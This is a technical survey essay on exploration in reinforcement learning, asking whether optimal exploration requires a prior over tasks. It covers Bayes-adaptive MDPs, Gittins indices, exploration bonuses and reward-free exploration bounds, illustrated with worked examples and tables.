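# Whether exploration can be optimal without a prior over tasks

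## What it means to explore for one task and for any task

Exploration is acting to find something out. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, exploration competes with exploitation, which is acting on present knowledge to earn reward now. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists robotics, game playing, medical treatment and portfolio management among the areas that involve such decisions. Exploratory steps usually earn no reward, so an agent needs a rule for deciding what is worth finding out. Researchers disagree about whether such a rule has to start from assumptions about the tasks the agent may face, or whether some ways of exploring are good whatever the task.

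A small example shows most of the difficulty. A robot is in a closed room with a locked box and a heating valve. A red key and a blue key hang on the wall. One opens the box, and the other permanently jams the lock. Turning the valve in one direction warms the room, and turning it in the other snaps the stem. A label under the box names the right key, and a plate behind the radiator shows which way to turn the valve. The robot has time to read either the label or the plate, but not both, before its owner asks for the contents of the box or for a warm room. The robot then gets one attempt at the task.

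| What the robot reads | Chance of success if the owner wants the box | Chance of success if the owner wants heat |
|---|---|---|
| The label | 1 | 1/2 |
| The plate | 1/2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either reading beats none, but nothing in the room settles which of them is better. That depends on what the owner will want.

### The room as a decision problem

The usual model for such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. In the room, a state specifies where the robot stands, which key it holds, whether the box is shut, open or jammed, and how the valve is set. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, for instance 1 for an open box and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of rewards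 over a run. Later rewards are often discounted by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, for some γ between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that knows its MDP can act optimally with a policy that depends only on the current state. An agent that is still learning needs a policy that also depends on its history, because the current state, which consists of the positions of the box and valve, doesn't record that the agent read "red" on the label.

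A task is an environment together with a reward function. The room allows eight tasks, one for each combination of two possible keys, two valve directions and two possible requests. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in much the same way. It covers training an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. In practice, these tasks mostly share their states and actions and differ in rewards, dynamics or starting points.

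A prior over tasks is a probability distribution over those eight possibilities before the robot has looked at anything. Suppose the two keys are equally likely, as are the two valve directions, and the owner will want the box with probability 0.8. Each of the four box tasks then has probability 0.2, and each of the four heating tasks has probability 0.05. If the robot reads "red" on the label, it drops the four tasks in which the blue key fits and doubles the probabilities of the others. This updated distribution is called the posterior.

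With these numbers, reading the label gives an expected return of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. Reading the plate gives 0.6, and reading nothing gives 0.5. The value of information is the gain in expected return from acting with a piece of information rather than without it, so it is 0.4 for the label and 0.1 for the plate. If the probability that the owner wanted the box were 0.2 instead, the two values would swap, even though the room would be the same. A policy is Bayes-optimal for a given prior if it has the highest expected return under that prior.

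Even a Bayes-optimal agent has regret, which is the return it loses compared with a policy that knew the task from the start. Such a policy would score 1 on all eight tasks, so the robot that reads the label has an expected regret of 0.1. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver first speeds up and brakes a few times to learn how the track grips, which makes the first run slower than that of a driver who already knew.

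The simplest setting for studying regret is the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, each of which gives rewards according to a fixed probability distribution that the agent does not know. For example, two hatches in the wall of the room might sometimes drop a token, one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues measure regret by adding up, over all rounds, the reward the best option would have given minus the reward the chosen one gave. A robot that tries the worse hatch in three of ten rounds has an expected regret of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 tokens. A bad choice of hatch uses up one round and leaves the same options open for the next, whereas the wrong key closes off the box for good.

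When returns begin to count also matters. Beck and colleagues distinguish between applications that count every episode from the first step and those that allow a free period and count only the episodes after it. A free period makes risk more attractive. If the lock and the valve were repaired overnight and only tomorrow's work counted, the robot could find the right key by trying one.

### Not knowing the room and not knowing the reward

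The robot doesn't know which key fits, which is a fact about how the world works, or what the owner wants, which is a fact about the reward. A mathematical model can include both unknowns. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) puts a joint prior on two sets of unknown parameters, one for transitions and one for rewards. *EUBRL* (2025) treats uncertainty about transitions and rewards together as uncertainty over possible MDPs.

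A learner can also be uncertain about only the dynamics or only the reward. In Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' running example, an online shop wants to maximise profit but does not know how customers will respond to its suggestions. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise places the prior on the parameters of the environment's dynamics. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward. It starts with a prior over the rewards for every state-action pair and narrows it down using expert demonstrations.

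The robot needs demonstrations because studying the label, for however long, leaves the probability that its owner wants the box at 0.8. Information about the reward must come from a separate source, such as a demonstration, an instruction, or the reward signal itself. In the setting that Beck and colleagues describe, the agent observes the reward it has just received at every step, because otherwise it could not learn an unknown reward function. When no such source is available during exploration, the agent must either explore based on a guess about the reward or explore in a way that doesn't require one.

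Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the environment can partly substitute for each other. Suppose the robot has time for two steps and can phone its owner to learn the task. It can guarantee success either by calling and then reading the relevant notice, or by reading both notices without calling. If the room has ten fixtures, each with its own notice, a robot that calls still needs only two steps, but one that can't call needs ten to guarantee success. Much of the argument about general exploration is about how large this gap gets in realistic environments and whether it can be reduced.

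### Four senses of "reward-general exploration"

People may mean any of four things by exploration that is useful whatever the agent's reward, and an argument for one often does not support another.

They may mean a drive that makes no reference to the outside reward, such as an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise, learning or control. Such a drive may or may not produce behaviour that is useful for every task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Play mode keeps the display running with random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. Viteri and colleagues prove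 that, under two standard rewards for hard-to-predict observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection. They judge exploration by a standard that also leaves out the outside reward. One policy explores at least as well as another if the record it collects can be turned, with some added randomness, into the record the other would have collected. By that standard, inspecting is strictly better. Two definitions of exploration can therefore both leave out the outside reward and still rank the same choices in opposite orders.

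In a second sense, exploration is general if it gives the agent enough data to do well on every reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) have an agent explore without a reward function, then give it one that an adversary may have chosen. Without interacting with the environment again, the agent must compute a policy whose expected return is within a small ε of the best possible. They note that this is harder than when the reward is known before exploration. In the room, the robot passes this test only if it reads both notices. If it has time for only one, it fails whichever it picks, because it would have to guess on one of the two requests.

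Good average performance under a broad prior is a weaker demand. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, studies agents that must produce a policy at once from a description of the reward, and scores them by their expected return over rewards drawn from a prior. Since nobody knows which rewards will come up, he chooses priors that assume little. One draws the reward of each state independently, as white noise; another makes rewards vary smoothly along the agent's paths; others put reward on one random target state or scatter it over several. He argues that a mixture of these has the best chance of covering the real tasks. The set-up assumes that the agent already has a dataset of transitions from the environment and that the description of the reward is complete. The prior therefore covers many rewards in a single environment, and what to inspect is settled before the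 method starts. An agent with a good average can also do badly on a particular task. The robot that reads the label averages 0.9 under the prior above but has only an even chance when the owner asks for heat.

Finally, exploration may be general in the sense that most reward functions favour it. This idea comes largely from the debate over whether advanced AI systems would seek power, where the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for a great many final ones is called instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects wordings of the claim that range from "a wide range of final goals" to "almost any final goal", both of which fall short of every final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information among the proposed intermediate goals, and makes "most" precise by imagining an agent whose final goals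 are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead take a reward function, reassign its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make a given action optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do this for a simplified Pac-Man, who can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, four of which favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar argument about the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Far more screens are reachable outside that room than inside it, so most reward functions that depend only on the screen at step 1,000 favour leaving the room by then.

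The optimal player in this argument already knows what lies outside the room, so the argument doesn't show that an agent should explore. Although most rewards favour being somewhere else, an agent that doesn't know the way out still has to find it. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the room at all.

### Four views and where they part

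On the Bayesian view, the best way to explore depends on a prior over tasks and can be calculated from it. In general, this means solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose states include what the agent has learned so far. For some bandit problems, the calculation can use the Gittins index, which assigns a single number to each option. Advocates of reward-free exploration hold that an agent can gather data once, before any reward is specified, and use that data for every reward. Others treat curiosity as a goal in itself and would have the agent pursue novelty or learning without a task to justify it. A fourth group keeps the Bayesian calculation but makes the prior as broad as possible; the extreme case is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. Supporters of these four views disagree about whether exploration can be complete before the reward is known, whether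 one piece of information can be better than another without a reward, whether to judge an agent by its average performance across tasks or its performance on the worst one, and how much return it should give up to prepare for tasks that may never come.

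## The view that optimal exploration depends on a prior over tasks

What is worth learning depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which in turn depends on what it has learned. The Bayes-adaptive MDP removes this apparent circularity by making the agent's knowledge part of the state, so that learning is a change of state like any other. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, credit the idea to Bellman and Kalaba (1959) and Martin (1967). Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, cite Duff (2002) for the formal definition.

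### Building the Bayes-adaptive MDP

An agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in, but has a prior over the possibilities, can use the pair (*s*, *h*) as its new state, where *s* is the ordinary state and *h* is the history of every state, action and reward so far. The prior and the history together determine the posterior, so the pair specifies both where the agent is and what it believes. In the closed room, standing at the box before reading the label and standing there after reading "red" are now different states.

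The reward for an action in (*s*, *h*) is the average of its rewards in the possible MDPs, weighted by the posterior. The transition probabilities are averaged the same way, which turns the robot's ignorance about its room into chance with known probabilities. Before the robot has read the label, turning the red key opens the box with probability ½ and jams it with probability ½. After it has read "red", the same action is certain to open the box. Reading the label leads to the "red" state half the time and the "blue" state half the time, even though the word on the label never changes.

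What remains is a known MDP, and the agent can solve it by planning. The value *V* of a state is the highest expected return from there on, and it satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that may follow it:

*V*(*s*, *h*) = max over *a* of E[ *r* + γ*V*(*s*′, *h*′) | *s*, *h*, *a* ]

The history *h*′ is *h* with the latest action, reward and state added, so the right-hand side already accounts for everything the agent will have learned by the next step. In the room, reading the label gives no immediate reward, but it leads to a state whose value is the 0.9 calculated earlier, whichever word is on the label.

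This is why a Bayes-optimal agent needs no exploration bonus. The value of the next state already includes the expected value of the new information, so the agent has a single quantity to maximise. Fellows and colleagues even call the exploration-exploitation dilemma a pathology of non-Bayesian methods. A Bayes-optimal agent still gives up reward now for knowledge later, but it calculates how much to give up, starting from its prior.

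### Two pulls and three priors

Optimal exploration depends on other features of the prior besides the expected reward of each option. Suppose an agent has two pulls and two arms. The known arm gives a reward of *L* every time. The unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent expects its reward to be ½ on average. Rewards are not discounted.

The agent's belief about the unknown arm is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). The agent adds 1 to *a* after a payout and 1 to *b* after a blank. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of ½ and treats every payout probability as equally likely. Beta(10, 10) and Beta(0.1, 0.1) have the same mean, but under Beta(10, 10) the agent is fairly sure that the arm pays about half the time, and under Beta(0.1, 0.1) it thinks the arm almost always pays or almost never does.

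After one payout, the agent's estimate of the unknown arm is *m*. If the agent starts with the unknown arm, it expects ½ from the first pull. Half the time it sees a payout, stays, and expects *m* from the second pull. The other half it sees a blank, switches to the known arm, and expects *L*. The total is ½ + *m*/2 + *L*/2. If it starts with the known arm, it learns nothing, so when *L* is at least ½ it pulls the same arm again, for a total of 2*L*. The two totals are equal when *L* = (1 + *m*)/3, and below that value the agent should try the unknown arm first.

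| Prior | Estimate after one payout | Try the unknown arm if *L* is below | Expected total from trying it when *L* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.917 | 0.639 | 1.258 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.556 | 1.133 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.524 | 0.508 | 1.100 |

When *L* is 0.6, two pulls of the known arm yield an expected reward of 1.2. The agent with the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior should therefore explore, and the other two should not, although all three expect the same reward from the unknown arm. Exploring lowers each agent's expected reward on the first pull by 0.1. For the Beta(0.1, 0.1) agent, the chance of moving from 0.6 to 0.917 on the second pull adds 0.158, which more than offsets that loss. Under Beta(1, 1), the chance of a better second pull adds 0.033. Under Beta(10, 10), it adds nothing, because the estimate stays below 0.6 even after a success and the agent returns to the known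 arm either way.

The pattern holds well beyond two pulls. In *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, Yu (2011) studies arms whose rewards follow any of a large family of distributions, including yes-or-no, normal and Poisson. He proves that, at a fixed expected reward, the break-even value of the known arm falls as the weight of prior evidence about the unknown arm rises. The less an agent knows about an arm, the more expected reward it should be willing to give up to try it. Yu also proves that an agent choosing between two unknown arms with equal expected rewards should start with the less familiar one, but only under geometric discounting (by powers of γ). He conjectures that this also holds for general discounting.

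### The Gittins index

With many unknown arms, the agent's state has to include its beliefs about all of them, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of arms. The Gittins index, which Gittins and Jones published in 1974, avoids this by giving each arm a number that depends only on the agent's beliefs about that arm. The agent pulls the arm with the highest number.

Each arm's index comes from comparing that arm alone with an alternative that pays a fixed amount λ on every pull. The agent may play the uncertain arm for as long as it likes and then switch to the alternative for good. If λ is very low, it should keep playing the arm, and if λ is very high, it should switch at once. The index is the value of λ at which playing the arm and switching at once are equally good. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) centers its explanation on this comparison.

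The usual formula follows from the comparison. While the agent plays the uncertain arm it collects that arm's rewards and forgoes λ per pull, with both discounted by a factor *d* per step. It breaks even when the expected rewards equal λ times the expected discounted number of pulls. The index is therefore the best ratio the agent can reach:

*G* = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[ Σ *dⁱrᵢ* ] / E[ Σ *dⁱ* ], with both sums running from *i* = 0 to τ − 1

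Here *rᵢ* is the reward from pull *i*, and sup means the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. The stopping time τ is a rule for when to give up on the arm, using only the results seen so far. The two-pull example is the case of this formula with *d* = 1 and at most two pulls. The best rule in that case is to stop after a blank and continue after a payout. This rule earns ½ + *m*/2 on average over an expected 1½ pulls, so the ratio is (1 + *m*)/3, the threshold found above.

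A sure alternative can stand in for all the other arms because those arms don't change while the agent plays a different one, so they remain available as a fallback. Scully and Terenin illustrate the result with boxes that an agent can pay to open, keeping only one prize in the end. One box is already open and holds 10. Box 1 costs 1 to open and holds 14 with probability 1/2. Box 2 also costs 1 and holds 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be better, with an expected payoff of 11 after costs, against 10.6 for box 2. But the agent may open both, and then starting with box 2 yields 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with box 1. The indices, 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, correctly put box 2 first, while scoring each box by its immediate benefit puts box 1 first.

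The values below come from a table in Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, which lists indices for binary rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. The success and failure counts each include 1 from the uniform prior, and the learning part is the index minus the expected reward.

| Successes, failures | Expected pay | Gittins index | Learning part |
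|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8699 | 0.3699 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.7844 | 0.2844 |
| 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0.6952 | 0.1952 |
| 6, 6 | 0.5 | 0.6504 | 0.1504 |
| 2, 3 | 0.4 | 0.6726 | 0.2726 |

An arm the agent has never tried is worth as much as a guaranteed reward of 0.87 per pull. An arm with two successes and three failures ranks above one with six of each, despite its lower success rate, because the agent can learn more from pulling it.

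The index is Bayes-optimal only if the agent plays one arm at a time, the arms are independent, an arm's state stays frozen while the agent plays others, and, in the standard bandit problem, the future is endless and geometrically discounted. When the number of pulls is limited, each pull leaves less time for every arm, so even the unplayed arms don't stay frozen. Villar and colleagues use a modified index for that case, which is usually close to optimal but not guaranteed to be. By that index, with 80 pulls left and no discounting, the agent should still prefer an arm with two successes and three failures to one with six of each. With 40 pulls left, it should narrowly prefer the more familiar arm.

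The closed room violates the conditions in a different way. If the robot learns that the red key fits, it also learns that the blue one doesn't, so the keys aren't independent. Trying the wrong key also ruins the other option. The room still has a Bayes-optimal policy, but the robot has to find it by solving the full Bayes-adaptive MDP.

Even where index rules work well, they don't maximise knowledge. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 148 patients and two treatments, with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Assigning patients at random produced about 59 successes on average, and the Gittins rule produced about 70, close to the 74 expected if every patient had received the better treatment. But the random design detected the difference between the treatments 81% of the time, and the Gittins design only 36% of the time. The Gittins rule quickly moves patients to whichever treatment is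 ahead and leaves few on the other for comparison, so an agent that explores to maximise return may learn less than one that explores to answer a question.

### Information, opportunity and the reward

The value of a state in the Bayes-adaptive MDP depends on both the agent's physical state and what the agent has learned. Lidayan and colleagues split this value into two parts. The value of opportunity, *V*(*s*, *h*₀), is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that still had only its prior. The value of information is the remainder, *V*(*s*, *h*) − *V*(*s*, *h*₀).

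Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a neighbouring bush gives a reward of −5. There is a 0.1 probability that the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. The caterpillar can instead visit the bush, stay if it has food and return if it doesn't, which is worth 600.

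An agent that plans as if its beliefs would never change misses this. It compares staying on the weed, worth 420, with moving to the bush and remaining there whatever it finds, worth 280, so it stays. It doesn't consider the plan worth 600, because that plan depends on what it will believe after looking. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common algorithms, including policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, behave roughly like this, and that this explains why exploration bonuses are popular. A bonus for novelty makes up for the information value that the algorithm leaves out, and a bonus for getting closer to a goal makes up for an underestimate of opportunity.

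To illustrate the split, suppose a caterpillar still on the weed learns whether the bush is rich or bare without giving anything up. Its position was worth 600 before it learned this. The position is worth 2,845 if the bush is rich and 420 if it is bare, so by this definition the good news has a value of 2,245 and the bad news a value of −180. The average of these two values, weighted by the prior, is 62.5, which is the most the caterpillar should give up to learn in advance which kind of bush it is.

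These values depend on the prior and the discount factor. If only 2 bushes in 100 were rich, going to look would be worth about 400 and the caterpillar should stay. If 1 in 10 were rich and the discount factor were 0.8, staying would be worth 105 and looking 100.5, so again it should stay. It would then never learn whether the bush is rich, and one caterpillar in ten would spend its life on the poorer plant while following the Bayes-optimal policy.

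A fixed bonus can't adjust to such changes, and a badly chosen one can make the agent prefer the wrong behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues prove that Bayes-optimal policies remain Bayes-optimal under one kind of bonus. This bonus assigns each history *h* a score φ(*h*) and adds γφ(*h*′) − φ(*h*) to the agent's reward at every step from *h* to *h*′. It may still help an imperfect learner find an optimal policy.

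A related measure asks how much exploration is still left to do. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, goes through every environment the agent still considers possible and takes the policy that would be best in it. He compares what that policy would really earn there with what the agent's model predicts for it. Exploration potential is the average size of the gap, weighted by the posterior:

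EP(*h*) = Σ over ν of *w*(ν | *h*) · | *V* of π\*ν in ν − estimated *V* of π\*ν |

Here ν is a possible environment, *w*(ν | *h*) is its posterior probability, and π\*ν is its best policy. Suppose an unknown arm pays either 0.9 or 0.1 on every pull, with equal probability, and a known arm pays 0.6. If the unknown arm pays 0.9, the best policy is to pull it, and the agent's estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.4. If it pays 0.1, the best policy is to pull the known arm, whose value the agent estimates correctly. The exploration potential is the average of these two errors, 0.2. Now suppose the known arm pays 0.95. The agent is just as uncertain about the unknown arm, but the exploration potential is zero because the known arm is best either way, so learning more would not improve the agent's choice.

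Leike's example has three arms with normally distributed payouts and means of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Pulling any arm gives the same amount of information. An agent that maximises information gain about the environment therefore keeps pulling the third arm long after it is clearly useless, and the number of these pulls grows in proportion to time. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first two arms, because it could still be wrong about which is better.

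Leike also shows that exploration potential tracks whether an agent will eventually act optimally in every environment it considers possible. If the potential goes to zero, an agent that gradually switches to the policy that is best under its model becomes optimal in the limit. The converse also holds, provided that each environment has a clearly unique best policy. Eventual optimality is a stricter goal than Bayes-optimality, since the caterpillar that rationally stays on its weed never achieves it. The measure still needs a prior, because the guaranteed bound on the agent's shortfall includes the exploration potential divided by the posterior probability of the true environment. A low potential therefore guarantees little if the agent considers the true environment very unlikely. Greedily reducing the potential did reasonably well in Leike's four-armed bandit test, though worse than Thompson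 sampling (described below), and he warns that it is generally a poor way to earn reward in MDPs.

### Where the prior comes from

Lidayan and colleagues read the prior as a description of how often the agent will meet each MDP in its domain. For the caterpillar, the prior describes how often butterflies lay their eggs beside a richer plant. For a game-playing agent, it describes which mazes or Atari games will come up. On this reading, the prior is a fact about the world, which a designer can estimate from a sample of tasks and can get wrong. If the prior were only someone's opinion, "optimal" would seem to mean only "optimal given the designer's beliefs", and this reading avoids that problem.

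Ghavamzadeh and colleagues take the prior to be information that the designer has and can express as probabilities. In their example, an online shop knows before serving anyone that a customer who buys one product of a brand will probably like others. If the shop ignored this for the sake of objectivity, it would waste suggestions learning it. For an agent with no such background, Fellows and colleagues list several conventional choices: an uninformative prior, one that is optimistic or pessimistic about unfamiliar states, or the worst prior the agent could face.

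The frequency reading is a good answer when there is a population of tasks to sample from. It doesn't help with a one-off problem, or with a deployment that differs from anything the designer has seen. The conventions don't settle which prior to use either. The three Beta priors in the two-pull example all treat payouts and blanks alike, and any of them could be called neutral, yet at *L* = 0.6 they lead to different decisions about whether to explore. The Bayesian calculation doesn't supply its own prior, and the objection is correct on that point.

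It doesn't follow that an agent can do without a prior. Someone who distrusts priors still has to decide what the agent does at *L* = 0.6. If the rule is to try the unknown arm whenever *L* is below 0.556, the agent acts as it would with a Beta(1, 1) prior, even if nobody stated that prior. Decision theorists have shown more generally that, under suitable conditions, every undominated strategy is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of such strategies. Leaving the prior unstated makes it harder to see whether it fits the tasks.

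### Whether anyone can compute the answer

The other standard complaint is that the Bayes-optimal policy takes far too much computation to find. According to Fellows and colleagues, the agent has to maintain a posterior over a model of its environment, average over that posterior to get its predictions, and then plan over every history that might occur. The planning alone is infeasible. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are 8²⁰ histories of twenty steps, or about a billion billion.

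Special structure can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve bandit problems. By the formulas that Villar and colleagues give, an approximate solution for three treatments and 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion calculations by working backwards through the joint states, but only 4,851 with the Gittins index. The reduction grows with the number of treatments, because the same table of indices works for all of them. But it depends on the conditions above, which few realistic problems meet. Scully and Terenin point out that index rules often perform well outside those conditions too, for example in searching for the best setting of an expensive experiment. In such cases they are good heuristics, but they are not guaranteed to be optimal.

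The substitutes used in general MDPs because they take less computation can fail to gather useful information. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws one possible MDP from the posterior at the start of each episode and acts as if it were the true one. Suppose the robot in the closed room uses this method, and reading a notice drains a little battery power. It might draw a task in which the red key fits and the owner wants the box, where the best policy is to use the red key at once. In all eight tasks, the best policy skips the notices, because an agent that already knows the task gains nothing by reading them. The robot therefore never reads the label, and it opens the box half the time.

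Fellows and colleagues prove that the existing Bayesian methods that learn values directly, without modelling the environment, solve a simplified problem and can fall arbitrarily far short of the Bayes-optimal policy. Their network learns that policy if it is trained to completion at each step. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the network came close to it after only a few training steps per observation, while idealised versions of two leading methods failed. This single simulated task is weak evidence of how the network would perform on larger problems.

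Intractability is a reason not to use the Bayes-optimal policy as a method, but a much weaker reason to reject it as a standard. Comparing the robot under Thompson sampling with that standard shows how badly it explores. It gets an expected return of 0.5, when it could have had 0.9 minus the small loss from reading. A faster computer would not resolve the worry about subjectivity, either. The network that Fellows and colleagues built takes a prior as input, like every other Bayesian method, and its designer still has to choose one.

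## The view that one round of exploration can serve every reward

Advocates of reward-free exploration argue that a designer doesn't need a prior over rewards if the agent can explore thoroughly before it has to perform. A reward changes what an agent should do, but not how the environment responds to its actions. An agent that has learned those responses accurately can therefore calculate a good policy for any reward it later receives.

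Exploring once for all rewards would be useful in practice. Jin and colleagues point out that engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they intended. An ordinary learning algorithm would have to collect new data after every change. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adds the case of recommendation systems, where users' reactions may arrive long after the recommendations.

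### Covering everything the agent can reach

In the test that Jin and colleagues set, the agent explores first and receives its reward afterwards. The exploration phase consists of a number of episodes, each *H* steps long and each starting afresh. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state, action and step, so the return lies between 0 and *H*. The agent's policy must come within ε of the best possible return. With high probability, the same data must suffice for all reward functions at once, even one that someone picks after studying the data because the data are least adequate for it. The fewer episodes of exploration an algorithm needs, the better it is.

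The agent can't visit every state equally often, because some states are hard to reach. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a certain state, whatever it does, and can never reach another. They call a state δ-significant at step *h* if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. The agent can ignore the other states. There are at most *S* of them at each of *H* steps, and an agent that reaches one can collect at most *H* reward from there, so ignoring them changes any policy's return by at most *H*²*S*δ. Choosing δ = ε/(2*SH*²) keeps this change to at most ε/2.

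To cover the significant states, the algorithm makes up its own rewards. For each state *s* and step *h*, it sets a reward of 1 for being in *s* at step *h* and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this artificial task is the one most likely to reach *s* at that moment. The agent practises each of the *SH* tasks with an existing learning algorithm and keeps the policies it finds, changing them so that they choose an action at random on arrival. It then gathers its data by running policies drawn at random from this collection. Jin and colleagues prove that, for every significant state, every action *a* and every policy π,

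*P*ᵖ(*s*, *a*, *h*) / μ(*s*, *a*, *h*) ≤ 2*SAH*

Here *P*ᵖ is the probability that π takes action *a* in state *s* at step *h*, μ is the same probability during data collection, and *A* is the number of actions. The factor *SH* appears because each task gets an equal share of the episodes, *A* because the agent picks actions at random after reaching a target, and 2 because the practised policies reach their targets at least half as often as the best ones would. A policy that looks good under a later reward therefore can't rely heavily on transitions missing from the data.

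### Why the same data work for any reward

The agent uses its records to estimate the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The expected return of a policy is the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of the probability of being in that state and taking that action at that step, multiplied by the reward. The probabilities depend on the environment and the policy, and the reward only weights them. With enough data, the agent can use its estimates to predict the return of every policy under every reward to within ε.

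Suppose the best policy for some reward earns 7. The model's estimate of its value is then at least 7 − ε. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, which must also be at least 7 − ε, so that policy actually earns at least 7 − 2ε. An approximate planning method may lose another ε. Jin and colleagues can therefore use any standard planner in the second phase.

Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, found a faster way to explore. After each episode, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on how wrong its model could be about the return of any policy under any reward. It adds up a term for each state-action pair that shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of visits, and carries the uncertainty about later steps back to earlier ones. The agent goes where this total is largest, and stops exploring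 when the limit on the error falls to ε/2. The 1/*n* term works like a novelty bonus, but its purpose is to guarantee performance on rewards supplied from outside.

### What it costs to serve every reward

Ménard and colleagues' algorithm needs about *H*³*S*²*A*/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can do better in the worst case when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Serving every reward therefore takes *S* times as many episodes as learning for a single reward that the agent knows from the start, which takes about *H*³*SA*/ε².

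Take an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, and set ε to 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible return. These are the leading terms of the bounds:

| Rewards to serve | Episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | *H*³*SA*/ε² | 4 × 10⁷ |
| A small class of rewards, chosen independently of the data | *H*³*SA*/ε² | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Every reward | *H*³*S*²*A*/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |

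The ratio between the rows is more informative than the numbers themselves. The theorem that Ménard and colleagues prove for every reward has a constant of more than two million, not counting logarithmic factors, and this constant reflects the proof method more than the difficulty of the task.

The extra factor arises because some rewards make the agent's estimation errors add up. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 1%, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. Its estimate of each state's probability will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. If a reward chosen beforehand gives 1 in 50 of the states and 0 in the rest, the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, and the agent's estimate of the action's expected reward is off by about half a percentage point. But if the reward gives 1 only in the states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated,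 the errors all add up, and the agent overestimates the expected reward by about 4 percentage points. Reducing this error to half a point would take about 60 times as many trials, and that multiple grows in proportion to the number of states.

Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from choices like this one. They put about *S* of them at the ends of a branching tree that the agent can navigate without error. For each choice, there is a reward under which only that choice matters, so the agent must learn about *S* probabilities for each action at each of about *S* places, which gives the factor *S*²*A*. The agent then stays where it lands and collects the same reward for the rest of the episode, so a small mistake loses up to *H* times as much reward, and correcting for that takes *H*² times as many episodes. Ridel and Cohen add the last factor of *H* by letting the agent wait at the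 start while the probabilities change. Under some rewards, there is only one good moment to leave, so the agent has to learn the probabilities for each moment separately.

The middle row of the table is what Li and colleagues call reward-agnostic exploration. The agent still explores without seeing a reward, but afterwards it has to handle only a limited number of reward functions, chosen without looking at its data. That number can be any fixed power of *S*, *A* and *H*. Li and colleagues prove that *H*³*SA*/ε² episodes are enough if ε is small enough, which matches the lower bound for an agent that knows its reward all along. Jin and colleagues had left open whether such a reduction in episodes was possible for a reward that existed from the start but stayed hidden.

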